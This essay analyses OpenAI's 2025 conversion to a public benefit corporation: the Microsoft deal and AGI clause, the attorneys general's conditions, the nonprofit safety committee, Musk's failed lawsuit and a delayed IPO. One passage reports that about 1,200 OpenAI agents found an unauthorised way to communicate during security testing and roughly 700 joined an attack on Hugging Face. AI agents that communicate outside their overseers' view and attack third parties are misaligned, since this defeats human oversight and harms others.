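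Siegler took the antitrust complaint for a bargaining threat, "albeit a rather crazy one". Within days Microsoft signaled that it might walk away from the talks and keep its existing contract, which paid it a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030. Siegler pointed out that this would endanger the whole conversion, and by September he thought Microsoft "seemingly holds the cards". He was mostly right, but Microsoft also stood to lose if the talks failed. Its profit share would pay nothing until OpenAI made a profit, while a deal would convert it into equity worth about $135 billion.

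SoftBank could cut its funding if OpenAI missed the year-end deadline, but Siegler saw "almost no way" that SoftBank would do so. It was buying stakes from existing holders at a valuation of $500 billion, while its earlier commitment let it invest at $300 billion. Every $3 billion it invested at the lower valuation would be worth $5 billion at the higher one.

This is a good argument, although investors probably assumed OpenAI would convert when they valued it at $500 billion. If the conversion had failed, some of SoftBank's discount might have disappeared. SoftBank never had to choose, because OpenAI finished converting two months before the deadline.

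### The AGI clause

Under its original contract, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's most powerful technology once OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. Siegler calls this term "The Clause". It apparently also barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI itself. Few people would have worried about either restriction in 2019, but by 2025 Altman was repeatedly hinting that AGI might be close.

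In September 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced a tentative agreement in a 49-word joint statement that gave no terms. Siegler guessed that OpenAI would try to complete the conversion that year, although the press had reported a delay into 2026. He also thought Microsoft would be free to pursue AGI and would keep some access to OpenAI's technology after 2030.

All three guesses were correct. OpenAI completed the change in October, Microsoft may now pursue AGI alone or with others, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032, including models built after AGI. Siegler reprinted his September passage and wrote that he had "nailed this all pretty well". The guess about timing deserves the most credit because it went against the reporting. The guess about access was easier, since Siegler had noted reports in May that Microsoft might accept less equity in return for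 access after 2030.

Siegler did not foresee that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. He had considered the old arrangement a "huge conflict of interest", because OpenAI's own board would make the declaration that cut Microsoft off. But he doubted that a panel could define AGI when the companies building it could not, and he asked who would be on it. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verifies AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end at that point or in 2030, whichever comes first, as Fortune (2025) also reported.

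OpenAI got something in return. It committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Siegler called that "a small price to pay".

Siegler called the longer access "a big win for Microsoft", and commercially it was. But the old clause had also protected the public. OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's licence excluded it. Not For Private Gain points out that this left OpenAI free not to commercialise AGI if that was best for humanity. Under the new terms, Microsoft can sell products built on AGI through 2032, and the nonprofit has no special right to govern it.

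### What could the attorneys general do?

When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, Siegler wondered whether Delaware and California could "even do anything about it" if effective control wasn't changing. He suspected that preventing the states from acting might be the point of the new plan.

They could, for two reasons. The nonprofit's control was changing, from running the business to choosing the people who run it. Even if it had not changed, the charity was still trading its right to future profits for shares, and the attorneys general could review that trade. The Delaware Department of Justice hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, to examine the deal. One of the department's stated aims was fair treatment for the nonprofit, both in money and in access to OpenAI's technology.

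The two offices had also influenced the plan before Siegler asked his question. According to Delaware, OpenAI dropped its December proposal after "engagement and prompting" from both attorneys general, which fits OpenAI's own explanation. In April, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent ten days after the May reversal, accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

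By September Siegler thought the states' pressure had become "far more acute". Several ChatGPT users had killed themselves, and one had also killed others. The attorneys general were suggesting that the move away from nonprofit status might be a mistake. He guessed that OpenAI wanted to finish before politicians held hearings on AI and mental health. He mentioned rumours that OpenAI might move its legal home, which the company denied.

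The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on 27 October, reflects both worries. OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in California and to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others. The second promise is weak because it sets no standard. The main conditions also have earlier origins, since Delaware had opened its review in October 2024 and OpenAI had conceded nonprofit control in May 2025. So the suicides probably explain OpenAI's hurry better than they explain the terms.

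In October, Siegler wrote that the attorneys general were "all about protecting the non-profit", not Microsoft. The conditions they obtained support his claim.

The nonprofit can appoint and remove the PBC's directors through a special class of shares, Class N. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, with some exceptions for acquisitions, create new shares that vote on directors.

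On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On everything else they can balance the two, as the directors of any PBC do. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board but can attend every PBC board meeting.

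California will continue to oversee OpenAI after the deal. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet with the state every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's board must be available twice a year. The PBC must publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission. The nonprofit must also give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or any weakening of its Class N rights. The state can hire experts to review the proposal at the nonprofit's expense.

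However, the nonprofit's board can give up its Class N shares, and with them its control. California would get notice but could not veto the decision, though it could still sue if it thought the directors had violated their duty to the mission. Nearly all of those directors also sit on the PBC's board.

### Is the mission safer or weaker?

In his posts on the deal, Siegler writes mostly about financing and says little about these safeguards. In October he went through Microsoft's terms one by one but did not mention the safety committee or the rule that puts the mission first.

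Tyler Whitmer, a commercial litigator who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had campaigned against the original plan. In *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours episode recorded a week after the deal closed, he said he thought the deal was certainly better than the December 2024 plan. He found it harder to call great compared with the structure it replaced, and "just a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been". Whitmer also co-wrote Not For Private Gain's comparison, so its similar verdict is not independent of his.

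| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit control | Runs the business | None | Appoints directors; approves safety decisions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop and assist a safer rival | Yes | Not by default | Yes, as a principle |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Yes | Almost none | Yes, over the nonprofit's powers and the agreed conditions |

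The PBC has to publish OpenAI's Charter, which contains the promise to stop and assist, as its guiding principles. But the coalition notes that the promise does not legally bind the PBC because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

The rule covers only safety and security, which leaves out a lot, including the coalition's example of lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests could easily conflict with the public's. The coalition also worries that the Foundation's warrant, with its tenfold target, rewards the charity for speed when it may need to slow the company down.

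OpenAI argues that capital serves the mission. In a statement Siegler quoted, Taylor wrote that the recapitalization would let OpenAI raise what it needed "to accomplish our mission". The Foundation's stake has also grown, to almost $200 billion by September 2026 according to Not For Private Gain (2026), and the Foundation has hired experienced people to give money away. It planned to spend at least $1 billion in its first full year of grants, which is under 1 percent of the stake. An American private foundation would have to pay out about 5 percent.

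The nonprofit may have more money for grants and still be unable to restrain the company. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". Kolter has since supplied some evidence, testifying in May 2026 that his committee had twice formally asked for model delays, had caused other delays by asking for more data, and had met no resistance. These were real interventions, though he didn't say why the committee asked for the delays, and it is unclear whether either request came after the restructuring.

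A harder test came that summer, when about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents found an unauthorised way to communicate during security testing. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. The coalition rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that puts the mission first on safety. One serious failure does not prove that directors put money before safety, and OpenAI has not said whether the committee knew of the earlier warning signs.

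The committee may lack the means to know. Whitmer warned in 2025 that relying on four volunteer directors without staff would be "a big failure mode". By September 2026 the coalition could find no sign that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, and the nonprofit still had no chief executive. The attorneys general required it to name a second director who serves only on its own board by late October, and it had not yet done so. The two directors who joined that July sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, and they run companies that are OpenAI customers.

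Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have been describing the nonprofit's whole role. Still, his description sounds more like the December 2024 plan than the one the attorneys general approved.

### Musk's lawsuit

Kolter and Taylor were testifying in Musk's 2024 suit, the most direct legal challenge to the restructuring. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, had continued to oppose the restructuring after the attorneys general settled, saying they "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal" in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

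Siegler had expected Musk to argue that his donations should count as an investment and earn him shares, and called this "a total wildcard". By the time of the trial, Musk was instead asking the court to undo the for-profit structure and direct $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust.

The jury in Oakland took two hours to reject Musk's claims on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the jurors found he had missed the three-year limit for filing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the advisory verdict and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, as well as the claim against Microsoft. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises to the charity. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested an appeal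 would be difficult because whether Musk had sued in time was a question of fact, and the jury had plenty of evidence for its answer.

The trial also produced old emails about Microsoft's early dealings with OpenAI, which Siegler (2026) discussed a week before the verdict. About 18 months before Microsoft's first big investment, nearly all its senior executives doubted OpenAI's prospects, and they seemed most concerned that it might leave for Amazon and criticise Microsoft as it left. Siegler called this "not exactly inspiring insight about the future of AI". The emails support his view that Microsoft took a real risk and did so for commercial reasons.

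### The planned share listing

Siegler wrote in September 2025 that OpenAI would probably need to go public fairly soon because it expected to spend so much. He thought the only way to go public was "to move on from their non-profit status", but OpenAI has since prepared a listing with the nonprofit still in control.

In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed for a listing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. By the end of that month it was reportedly considering a delay, which Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, attributed to Altman's wish for a $1 trillion valuation.

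Altman gave a different reason in September. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reported that he ruled out a listing in 2026 and called it an "ill-advised moment" to go public, given the work still to do on safety and alignment. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, likewise wrote that the markets were not the cause. Both reasons could be true. If safety was the main one, the delay would be a rare case of OpenAI putting its mission ahead of raising money, but a company holding out for a better price would also have reason to describe the delay that way.

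A stock market listing would not by itself end the nonprofit's control, since its Class N rights last as long as it keeps those shares. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that these rights and the safety committee's contractual powers will remain in force after a listing. Issuing new shares would still weaken the nonprofit's position slightly, because a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove directors. When the nonprofit owned 26 percent, removing a director without its votes would have required about 90 percent of the other shares. If its stake has fallen to about 22 percent, as the 2026 funding suggests, roughly 85 percent would be enough, and each sale of new shares to the public would lower that figure further.
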